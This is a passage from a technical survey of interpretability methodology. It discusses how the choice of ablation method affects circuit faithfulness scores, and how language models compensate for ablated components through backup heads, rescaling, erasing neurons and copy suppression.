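(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, such as the logit difference, and M is the intact model. C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit performs like the whole model, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated one.

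*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this formula with mean ablation and adds a completeness score, which applies the same formula to the model with only the circuit ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can do the task.

Rajamanoharan's defence of the zero reference doesn't apply to circuits. The choice of reference has no effect on L_patched for an autoencoder, but the replacement value for a circuit determines m(∅) and also affects m(C), because it replaces everything outside the circuit. Switching from zero to the mean can therefore change which of two circuits scores higher.

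### Scores below 0 and above 1

Suppose a model has two components. One adds 4 to the logit difference and the other subtracts 2, so the intact model scores 2. Zeroing both gives 0. A circuit containing only the helpful component has a faithfulness of 2, and one containing only the harmful component has a faithfulness of −1. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) also attributes scores above 1 to heads that contribute negatively to the task.

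A score below 0 means that the partial circuit performs worse than the fully ablated model. If the ablation uses zeros, this contradicts the claim that zero ablation does the most damage. In the example, the harmful component's output of −2 hurts performance more than an output of zero would.

The losses that Rajamanoharan and colleagues list for Gemma-7B contain a real case, although they did not present it as one. Zeroing the residual stream after the last layer erases everything the model has computed, which makes this the fully ablated model. Its loss is 12.45, the same as for blind guessing. Zeroing only the MLP in that layer gives a loss of 26.11. If we treat the rest of the model as a circuit and use the negative of the loss as m, its faithfulness is

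(12.45 − 26.11) / (12.45 − 2.54) = −1.38

Zeroing the last MLP and every other component gives less than half the loss of zeroing the last MLP alone. With the last MLP zeroed, the other components' actual outputs do more damage than zeros would.

Scores above 1 are easy to mistake for success. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied sentences that readers tend to misread at first. If "After the politician signed the bill" is followed by a comma, the politician signed the bill, but if it is followed by "was", the bill is the subject of a new clause. They measured the difference in probability between the two continuations in Pythia-70m, a small model, and looked for the sparse-autoencoder features that affected it most. A circuit of 65 features had a faithfulness of 3.48. For another type of sentence,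 such as "The guitarist knew the song", a circuit of 155 features had a faithfulness of 0.20.

Hanna and Mueller took both results to mean that important features were missing. Getting close to 1 would have required many hundreds of features. The circuit that scored 3.48 exaggerated the model's preference, probably because it left out features that reduce that preference.

They also defend zeroing as a way to ablate autoencoder features, though they call it unprincipled for neurons. A feature is active only when it makes an activation differ from the activation's average, so switching the feature off should bring the activation closer to that average. Delisle and Tan found a complication in models with massive activations, where several features may jointly reproduce the dominant direction while their contributions in other directions cancel out. Zeroing one of them breaks the cancellation,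 so a large drop can come from what the remaining features add. In four models, removing only the part of each important feature that lay outside the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the average damage from removing the whole feature.

A faithfulness score of 1.5 is better than 1 if the goal is to find the components that help performance, but worse if the goal is to reproduce the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a separate measure for each goal. Both are calculated from a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The first is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The second is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better, because scores on either side of 1 add to the area.

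MIB's results also imply that some faithfulness scores fell outside the range from 0 to 1. If every partial circuit had a faithfulness of 0, the area between the faithfulness curve and 1 would be about 0.75. One method, which selects connections by the similarity of the vectors at either end, had an area of 0.83 for Llama-3.1 8B on the indirect-object task, so at least one of its circuits must have scored below 0 or above 2. MIB uses counterfactual ablation, so a negative score would show that a partial circuit can score below the fully ablated model under that method too, but it would not be evidence about zero ablation.

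### How the ablation method moves the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested how much such choices matter for the handmade indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. This score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, with no fully ablated reference. A negative score therefore means that the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, not necessarily that it does worse than ∅.

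Depending on the method, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Ablating individual connections gave much higher scores than ablating whole components. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Ablating every token position, instead of respecting the positions specified in the circuit, also lowered scores. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with specific connections and positions, had a median score well over 100%.

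The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 288%, because the second prompt scores 500%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can match the model on average but not on many of the prompts.

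They also showed that the ablation method partly determines which circuit is correct. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One attention head needs to know the position of each character, but nothing else from its input. Resampling leaves this information intact because positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection that carries it appears unnecessary. The same connection appears essential under zero ablation, which destroys the information. Earlier researchers had judged three automatic circuit-finding methods against the zero-ablation circuit, even though the methods used or approximated resampling. None fully recovered that circuit, but all three perfectly recovered the resampling circuit.

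The right circuit depends on whether the task includes working out the positions. In the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for those who take that behavior as given and want to know how the model picks the right name.

The size of the difference varies by task. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* found that mean ablation tended to give higher faithfulness than zero ablation on two tasks, comparing numbers and completing Python documentation. The two methods were about equal on the indirect-object task.

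Recent circuit papers have moved away from zero ablation but haven't settled on one replacement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures faithfulness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model, and tests whether circuits are sufficient by resampling everything outside them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation, on the grounds that patching between matched prompts misses any component whose output is the same within each pair, even if that output differs between pairs and the task depends on it.

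Mueller and colleagues used counterfactual ablation, with fixed pairs of prompts, for all of MIB's circuit evaluations. Each component therefore takes a value it would really have on some input, and every method gets the same test. This choice also favours methods that use the same ablation to find their circuits. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, a fast method for estimating the importance of connections had an area of 0.03 between its curve and 1 when it used counterfactual values, compared with 0.29 for mean values and 0.30 for optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage because the counterfactual circuits came from conditions closer to the test. The gap therefore doesn't show that the other circuits would be worse under their own ablation.

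## Telling whether the model has compensated for an ablation

Recovery and faithfulness scores both depend on the total effect of an ablation, which includes how later layers respond. *The Hydra Effect* reports that, for most layers and prompts in the model it tested, ablating a layer lowered the logit of the right answer by less than the layer's direct effect. The paper describes the expected result as a drop at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that relied on its output. By that reasoning, ablating an attention head that adds 0.5 to the logit should lower it by at least 0.5.

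When that happens, later parts of the network must have compensated. To detect this, the researcher has to measure both the direct effect and the total effect.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use this formula:

self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the component's direct effect)

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The logit is measured relative to the average over the vocabulary, so the same shift in every logit doesn't count.

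The measurement takes two runs:

1. In the intact run, record the logit and the component's output. Multiply the output by the weights that turn the residual stream into the correct token's logit. This gives the direct effect.
2. In the ablated run, record the new logit and calculate the direct effect of the replacement value in the same way.
3. Take the change in each quantity and subtract.

Transformers rescale the residual stream just before computing the logits. The researcher keeps this scale at its value in the intact model when calculating both direct effects, so that any change in scale counts as part of the model's response.

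Step 2 is trivial for zero ablation, because a vector of zeros has a direct effect of exactly 0. A value resampled from unrelated text usually has a direct effect close to 0, but a mean may not. If a head boosts the right answer on every prompt in the reference set, its mean output will still boost that answer after the ablation, and a researcher who skips step 2 will mistake this boost for repair.

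For a zeroed head with a direct effect of 0.5, the possible results look like this:

| Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No net response from later layers |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Repair overshoots, and the logit is higher without the head |
| −0.9 | −0.4 | Later layers do worse without the head |

Rushing and Nanda call the last case downstream breakage. The signs are reversed for a head that lowers the correct answer's logit. Removing the head raises the logit, repair brings it back down, and the self-repair is negative.

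The formula gives a net figure, so if one later head contributes 0.4 more after the ablation and another contributes 0.4 less, the self-repair is 0 even though both have reacted. Calculating the direct effect of every later layer in both runs, as *The Hydra Effect* does, will show these changes. The formula is also of little use for heads that mainly supply information to other heads. These heads have almost no direct effect, so the formula shows little or no self-repair even if another head takes over their job.

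### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first noticed self-repair in the indirect-object task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out the circuit for this task by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and later researchers have often re-tested it. Three of its heads, the name movers, attend to the name that should complete the sentence and copy it to the output. They have the largest positive direct effects of any heads on the logit difference, which averages 3.56 in the intact model.

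Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name mover heads at once to check whether they had missed any others. The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18. They then searched again for heads with a large direct effect, found new ones, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

These eight heads were already active before the ablation. Four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

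The total effect alone would have suggested that the name movers hardly matter to the model's output. A faithfulness score can also fail to reveal the backups. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backups or the heads that work against the right name, and it matched the intact model's logit difference about as well as the full circuit did. The name movers are intact in such a test, so leaving out their backups has little effect on the score.

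Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero, so the network has to cope with missing parts. They had studied only one task in one small model, and they left open whether the effect occurred in other tasks or models.

### Compensation between layers

*The Hydra Effect* tested the dropout explanation on a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts from the same set, then measured the logit of the intact model's top answer. Each ablation used 15 other prompts because the effect of a single substitution varied a great deal.

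The paper's main example is an ablation of attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then added much more to the answer's logit than it had in the intact model, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers, which had lowered the answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, so a layer with a direct effect of 1 would show a total effect of only about 0.3. The direct effect also predicted the amount of compensation fairly well. A linear fit explained 92% of the variance at layer 23 of 32, where the relationship was closest.

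The pattern was different in the first and last layers. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect even though the layer had almost no direct effect, presumably because much of the later computation builds on it. The effects of the last layers were almost entirely direct, since few layers come after them to respond. Comparing direct with total effects is therefore most useful for detecting repair in the middle and later parts of a model.

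The experiment shows that a model can develop self-repair without dropout. It doesn't rule out that dropout made GPT-2's backups stronger.

Heimersheim and Nanda find the 70% figure somewhat reassuring, because the remaining 30% of a large effect is usually still big enough to notice. Ranking components by the remaining effect works only if the model compensates for roughly the same share of each component's effect.

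### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda's measurements suggest that it does not. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, its training dataset, and resample-ablated each attention head in turn. Earlier studies had tested for repair on narrow tasks rather than ordinary text, and *The Hydra Effect* had removed whole layers rather than single heads.

Rushing and Nanda found many heads whose ablation lowered the correct token's logit by less than the lost direct effect, including some in the last layer. They found the same in other models of various sizes and families. Most heads matter on only a few tokens, so they also averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers still showed self-repair, but it was usually partial, and ablating these heads still changed the logit by a small but noticeable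 amount on average.

The amount of repair varied too much to fit a simple rule, such as the model repairing 70% of every late head's effect. Some heads had far more of their effect restored than others, and the same head could be repaired on one token but not on another. Plots of direct effect against change in logit on 5,000 tokens, for four heads in Pythia-410M, showed no clear relationship for two of the heads, one of which had substantial direct effects. On some tokens the repair was larger than the lost effect, so the model did better without the head.

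Rushing and Nanda don't give an overall percentage for repair, because dividing self-repair by the direct effect often produces meaningless values. If a head's direct effect is 0.01 logits and the self-repair is 0.2, the result is 2,000% repair. Reporting self-repair in logits, along with its spread over tokens, is safer.

They are fairly optimistic that circuits can still be found despite this, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and should stay at the top of the list even if their measured effects shrink by a large fraction. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be missed. The argument also assumes that repair is incomplete. The name movers are a difficult case for that assumption, since ablating the three heads with the largest positive direct effects reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

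Some kinds of attention heads seem to have no backup. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that GPT-style models do not appear to compensate when the heads they use to continue a repeated sequence are ablated.

### What this says about zero ablation

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mean or resample ablation. It shows that removing an important component doesn't always make performance collapse, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of zero ablation. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because they found its results noisy.

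Zero ablation also makes self-repair harder to interpret. Suppose later layers restore 0.3 of a head's lost effect, but the zeros also put some of those layers into an unfamiliar state that causes a further loss of 0.7. The formula gives −0.4, which looks as if the ablation only did damage, although the model did compensate. If resampling the same head gives a self-repair of 0.3, the difference suggests that spoofing is offsetting the repair. A researcher who has to use zero ablation can run this comparison on the few heads that matter most.

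Rushing and Nanda report one comparison that includes zero ablation. They ablated a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only the final rescaling of the residual stream can change in response. On some tokens the head had been raising the correct token's logit, yet zeroing the head raised that logit further. Judged by that logit, zeroing the head did less damage on those tokens than leaving it unchanged. However, rescaling affects every token's logit, so the correct token's probability may not have risen. They note that zeroing doesn't always have such an extreme effect.

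Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may help explain an old pruning result from Michel and colleagues, who zeroed a model's heads one at a time and found that many of these ablations did little harm. But those experiments didn't measure direct effects, so they can't confirm the explanation.

### Which layers a model can lose

Deleting a layer amounts to zeroing it, so the evidence on whole layers includes some cases of actual zeroing. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) cites work by Lad and colleagues (2024) in which models kept 72–95% of their predictions after the researchers deleted or swapped middle layers.

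Ablating the first layers does more damage. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small still performed well when Wang and colleagues ablated any one of its MLP layers except the first. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) notes that the first MLP layer strongly affects GPT-2's output whatever the task. This fits the large total effects that *The Hydra Effect* found for early layers.

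In the Gemma-7B losses reported by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, zeroing the last MLP layer left the model worse than blind guessing, while zeroing the last attention layer did far less damage. The first layer is therefore not the only indispensable one in that model.

A model that can do a task without any one layer may still fail when several are removed. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the MLP layers after the first, GPT-2 small could no longer do the task. The layers may compensate for each other, or each may make a small contribution that the model can do without. Checking only whether the top answer stays the same can't distinguish these explanations, because a model that starts with a logit difference of 3.56 can lose 2 and still choose the right name.

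Garg and Beck also disabled attention layers in a model with ten attention layers and no MLP layers. They made all eight heads in one layer at a time attend equally to every token so far, and tested the model on number sequences in which 10% of the entries were wrong. Accuracy averaged 95.3% across the ten layers, compared with 94.9% for the intact model. If any single layer had been essential, disabling it would have lowered the average to 90% or less. But heads that attend equally to everything still pass on information about the current input, so this was a milder test than zeroing the layer.

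### When the corrupted run recovers

Experiments that restore clean activations need a corrupted run in which the model fails at the task. If the model still gives the right answer, there is no lost performance to recover, so every component looks unimportant.

Causal tracing, a noise-based method for locating facts, is prone to this problem. The noise usually has a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. Heimersheim and Nanda, citing Zhang and Nanda, say that the model can still recover the correct completion when the noise is only slightly weaker.

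Even noise at the usual strength leaves more of the answer than other corruptions do. Zhang and Nanda compared several on the indirect-object task:

| Corruption | Average probability of the original right name |
|---|---|
| None | 0.481 |
| Noise on the second mention of the repeated name | 0.129 |
| The other name in place of that mention | 0.03 |
| Three unrelated names | 0.0005 |

The 0.129 could arise without any repair. Both names still appear once in the noised prompt, so a model that has no information about which one is repeated could still pick the right one by chance. The name movers' attention fits this explanation. On the noised prompts they split it between the right name (0.26) and the wrong one (0.21), whereas on clean prompts the right name received 0.58.

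Noise can also disrupt the model in ways that restoration doesn't undo. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of the heads that normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This recovered all of the lost logit difference when the names had been swapped, but only 49% when noise had been added. They recommend swapping in a similar word wherever a matched prompt exists, and using noise only where none exists.

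Garg and Beck studied recovery from corrupted inputs for its own sake. They trained the ten-layer model on clean number sequences, then replaced some of the numbers and tested whether it could still predict the next one. One of their corruptions, which they call "zero ablation", replaces numbers in the input with 0 rather than setting activations to zero, so their results are not evidence about zeroing components.

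With 10% of the numbers replaced by 0, the model was right 94.9% of the time. Accuracy fell to 67.0% with 30% replaced and 22.6% with 50% replaced. The good result at 10% is perhaps not very surprising, because Garg and Beck never corrupted the last number, and when a sequence rises by the same amount each time, two intact neighbours are enough to work out the step. The model had also trained with dropout, so its training included missing activations, though no corrupted sequences.

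They also found recovery in five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Deleting or replacing words did the most harm, misspelling them did less, and adding irrelevant sentences did the least. Irrelevant sentences would therefore make a poor corrupted reference.

Where a researcher restores the clean activations also matters. In the first layer of the ten-layer model, restoring a corrupted position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring the uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, because attention had carried the effects of the corruption to them. A researcher who restored only the corrupted positions in a late layer would find almost no effect and might wrongly conclude that those tokens didn't matter.

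Garg and Beck also looked for signs of recovery inside the model by comparing its activations at the final position in the clean and corrupted runs. In the ten-layer model, the cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way) stayed near 0.95 when the model recovered and fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when it failed. In the pretrained models, recovery and failure often looked alike, especially under mild corruption. Measuring the corrupted run's accuracy or logit difference before restoring anything is more reliable.

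Each new model needs that check, because tolerance to corruption depends on training. Garg and Beck trained their ten-layer model further on sequences with half the numbers corrupted. Before this training, its accuracy fell to 50% when about 40% of the numbers were corrupted. Afterwards, it fell to 50% only when about 90% were corrupted, and accuracy on clean sequences barely changed.

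## What produces the compensation: rescaling, erasing neurons and standing counterweights

Some self-repair comes from the final rescaling, without any later attention head or MLP layer changing its output. The rescaling divides the residual stream vector by a factor proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the model's output.

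### Rescaling the residual stream

Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head in the last layer of a Pythia model. In these models, the attention and MLP layers at the same depth read the same input, so no component reads what a last-layer head writes, and only the scale factor can change when the head is ablated. Here r is the final residual stream, S is its scale factor, and u is the vector of weights that turns the stream into the right token's logit.

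1. In the intact run, the logit is (r · u)/S.
2. The ablation changes the head's output by Δh. The stream becomes r + Δh, with a new scale factor S′.
3. The new logit is (r · u + Δh · u)/S′.
4. Direct effects use the intact scale, so the change in direct effect is (Δh · u)/S. Substituting this and subtracting the old logit gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

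The first term is the boost to the logit that the token already had, and the second is the lost direct effect, slightly magnified. The first term can be larger, because a single head's direct effect is seldom above 1 while the logit may be 10 or more. The table uses an illustrative logit of 15.

| S/S′ | Change in direct effect | First term | Second term | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.200 | −0.200 |
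| 1.02 | −0.2 | +0.300 | −0.204 | +0.096 |
| 1.02 | −1.0 | +0.300 | −1.020 | −0.720 |
| 1.05 | −0.2 | +0.750 | −0.210 | +0.540 |

In the second row, removing a head that helped the right answer raises that answer's logit. The self-repair is 0.096 − (−0.2) = 0.296, which is more than the 0.2 the head had contributed. The logit rises whenever the lost direct effect is smaller than logit × (1 − S′/S), which is about 0.29 here.

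Switching to the logit difference doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a wrong token has a logit of 5, which the head doesn't directly affect. The difference is 10 before the ablation. Removing the head's direct effect lowers it to 9.8, but rescaling by 1.02 brings it back to 9.996, so the head looks irrelevant. Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it can't change which token has the highest logit, but it makes the model more confident.

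How often the stream shrinks depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda tested a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. S/S′ exceeded 1 on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that on such tokens other components are predicting the same token as the head, so the head's output points the same way as much of the stream. An output resampled from unrelated text probably doesn't, so it fails to restore the lost length. Zero ablation shortens the stream more because zeros add no length. If h is the head's output and q is the rest of the stream, zeroing the head lowers the squared length by 2q · h + |h|², which is positive unless h points clearly against q. A resampled output h′ adds back 2q · h′ + |h′|², which is sometimes more than the ablation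 removed.

This explains how zeroing a helpful head in Pythia-160M could raise the correct token's logit. But for one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, all three ablations changed the scale factor by similar amounts.

### Erasing neurons

Heads before the last layer are followed by other components, some of which counteract whatever the model currently predicts. *The Hydra Effect* reported this behavior in late MLP layers and suggested that they partly erase what earlier layers have written.

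Rushing and Nanda explain how erasure produces self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7 from the same logit. The head's direct effect is 1, but the two together add only 0.3. Zeroing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 and the self-repair is 0.7. No other component has taken over the head's work, and in this case the total effect of 0.3 measures the head's contribution better than the direct effect does.

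This works only if the neuron responds to the head. If both responded to some earlier component, the neuron would still subtract 0.7 after the head was removed.

Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Pythia-160M whose output feeds into the final MLP layer. They took the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most for the ablation, and for each one identified the neuron that contributed most to the compensation. Most of these neurons lowered the correct token's logit in the intact run and lowered it less after the ablation, although the layer as a whole usually raised that logit.

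A few neurons can account for much of the repair. On over 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, the top neuron out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer restored 10% of one head's direct effect. But the neurons involved change with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in a layer also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled, so the erasing neurons are only part of the layer's response.

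### Copy suppression

An attention head can have the same effect. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe one in layer 10 of GPT-2 small that acts against repetition:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

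To check this account, McDougall and colleagues kept only the parts of the head's behaviour that fit it and mean-ablated the rest. Over a large sample of web text, this preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The head lowers the model's loss overall, because repeating an earlier word is often a mistake.

In the indirect-object task, repeating an earlier name is correct, so the head works against the right answer. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of that name and gives the head less to suppress. If the head's contribution to the logit difference goes from −1.5 to −0.5, that counts as a repair of 1, even though the head still pushes the output towards the wrong name.

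McDougall and colleagues ablated all three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution rose. This head and a similar one in layer 11 accounted for 39% of the total rise, nearly all of it through copy suppression. Much of the rest came from the backup name movers, which had no large negative effect in the intact model but began to contribute after the ablation. McDougall and colleagues concluded that the backup heads use a qualitatively different mechanism.

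### The dose of an ablation

An ordinary ablation compares only two states of the model, intact and ablated, so it can't show whether a later component switches on once a signal is gone or responds in proportion to how much of the signal is left. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the replacement value in steps.

Ahmad and colleagues gave four models statements to judge as true or false. The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families and had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53–57% of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core.

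Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on a prompt and a(x′) its activation on the partner. Write m for the midpoint of the two and Δ for a(x′) − a(x). Replacing the activation with a value v then gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its own value, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value, as in counterfactual ablation. At a dose of 0, the neuron is at the midpoint and favours neither verdict. Zero ablation sets v to 0, so its dose is 2m/Δ, which depends on where the two activations lie.

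| Activation on the prompt | Activation on its partner | m | Δ | Dose from zeroing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0 | −4 | 0 | Removes the contrast |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 | Goes beyond the partner's value |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | +2 | Strengthens the original signal |

The last two rows show the same pair of activations with the prompts exchanged. Zeroing such a neuron pushes one prompt past its full counterfactual and exaggerates the other prompt's own signal.

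The second version of the Rome-and-Paris toy model, with outputs of 10 and 6, is an example. Zeroing the component gives the Colosseum prompt a dose of −4, which changes the answer from Rome to Paris, with a loss of 6.48. It gives the Louvre prompt a dose of +4, which increases Paris's lead over Rome from 1 to 7. The loss on that prompt still rises by 1.30, because the outputs no longer match the intact model's. But a researcher scoring by logit difference would find that zeroing the component had improved performance there.

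Other ablations don't give a fixed dose either. The dose from mean ablation averages 0 when the reference set contains both classes equally, but it can be large for a pair with a very small Δ. The largest in this data was 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of task prompts tends to give a dose near 1 or −1, depending on whether the drawn prompt has the same verdict as the original.

### Counterweights and relays

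Ahmad and colleagues next measured how later parts of the model respond to each dose. They chose 81 directions downstream of the core, most of them single neurons, whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "fake". To measure each direction's support for the correct verdict, E, they replaced its activation with its value on the partner prompt, holding the core at the same dose on both prompts, and recorded how far the correct verdict's lead fell. A negative E means the direction was reducing that lead.

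For doses between −1 and 1, they propose a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes using information from elsewhere in the model, and γ is the direction's response to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction a relay if γ is positive and a counterweight if γ is negative.

The strongest counterweight in Qwen has an own value of about −1.79 and a γ of about −1.16. The line gives these values, next to the measured ones where there are any in the main experiment:

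| Dose | E from the line | E measured (true statements) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −2.95 | −2.86 |
| 0 | −1.79 | |
| −1 | −0.63 | −0.50 |
| −3 | +1.70 | +2.93 |
| −7 | +6.34 | +4.08 |

Moving the dose from 1 to 0 reduces the neuron's opposition by about 1.16. This would count as compensation in an ablation study, although the neuron still opposes the correct verdict. Ahmad and colleagues restrict the law to doses between −1 and 1 because, as the last two rows show, the line is too low at −3 and much too high at −7. It is therefore unreliable for a zero ablation that sets the dose to −2 or +2.

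Of the 81 directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the other 13 had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The predictions were typically off by no more than 9% of each direction's range of responses. A line would not fit so well if a component's response stayed flat until the signal had nearly gone and then switched on. But a quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error at the new doses, so the relationship is only approximately linear.

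Any constant replacement, including zero, gives the two prompts in a pair equal and opposite doses, so under the law the γλ terms cancel when averaged over the pair and only the own values remain. For the Qwen neuron, zero ablation and mean ablation should therefore release the same 1.16 of opposition on average, which restates the no-information claim. The two ablations can still differ on individual prompts, and they can also differ on average when the doses fall outside the range where the linear relationship holds.

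Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using two name movers as the core and pairs of prompts with the names swapped. Of the ten known circuit heads in later layers, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.886, and the next steepest was −0.127.

Two of the remaining three heads hardly responded. The third, the other negative head that McDougall and colleagues had studied, had a curved response. The curve became nearly straight when the researchers added the copy-suppression head to the core, which suggests that the third head had been responding partly through the copy-suppression head. But adding heads to the core until the law fits makes the law harder to refute. The count of seven also depends on how the researchers calculate the reference value. With the method they used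 for the larger models, all ten heads pass.

### One rule or several causes

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, which is that later components already oppose the core in the intact model and ablating the core releases this opposition. Rushing and Nanda had called self-repair noisy and thought a single clear mechanism unlikely.

The evidence that the response exists before the ablation is fairly good. The same directions respond in the four models before instruction training. A direction's slope also tends to be larger in magnitude when its input weights align with the core's output weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), and ablating the core doesn't change these weights. The alignment is limited evidence, though, because it predicts the direction's effect in the intact model about equally well and doesn't predict the slope's sign.

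Rushing and Nanda also found a result consistent with this view in an experiment without ablation. They added the output of a head in GPT-2 medium back to the head's own input. The head's direct effect fell, and it fell further when they added three or five times the output. Other heads instead strengthened their effect.

The response may not always be a release of opposition. A component needs only a negative slope to count as a counterweight, so the label also covers components that help in the intact model and help more after the ablation. One attention direction in Mistral has an own value of 0.302 and a slope γ of −0.083. On the fitted line, its support for the correct verdict rises from 0.22 to 0.30 as the dose drops from 1 to 0, so it never opposes that verdict in this range.

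The same problem arises with the backup name movers. Five of the seven GPT-2 heads that follow the law are backups, and McDougall and colleagues found no large negative effects among the backups in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda speculate instead that several heads may be able to do the same job, with the earliest one doing it and signalling that it is done. The backups also moved names when researchers fed them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. A graded response to the earlier head's signal would give a negative slope, but it would mean that the backups take over when that head fails to do the job.

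Differences in dose may explain some of the noise. If a component's slope is fixed but the dose varies from prompt to prompt, its measured repair will vary too. Nobody has yet shown that this accounts for the variation on ordinary text. The dose is only defined relative to a partner prompt, and most sentences in a training set have no obvious partner. Varying doses also wouldn't explain why different neurons do the repair on different prompts, unless their slopes change with the context.

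Effects measured with the same slope formula can have different mechanisms. Copy suppression and erasure can both produce a negative slope, but copy suppression works through where a head attends, and erasure works through what a neuron reads from the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether a direction responds because its own activation changes or because later components use its output differently.

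Their main evidence comes from one kind of task, and they measured the verdict at a single token position. They also selected directions whose output weights involve words about truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold elsewhere. They accept that some component could be inactive in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation, which would contradict their explanation. Their results support a graded, pre-existing response as a common form of self-repair on matched prompts, but don't show that it is the only form.

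### Two estimates of the rescaling effect

The studies also give different percentages for the role of normalisation, but the percentages measure different things. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of repair to the change in scale factor, while Ahmad and colleagues put its share at no more than 4.5%.

The 30% is a share of the ablated head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda calculated the share for each token in the 2% where each head had the largest direct effect, limited each value to between 0 and 100%, and averaged the results. They warn against treating the figure as precise. An average of 30% could mean that rescaling restores about a third of the effect on every one of these tokens, or that it restores all of the effect on 30% of them and none on the rest.

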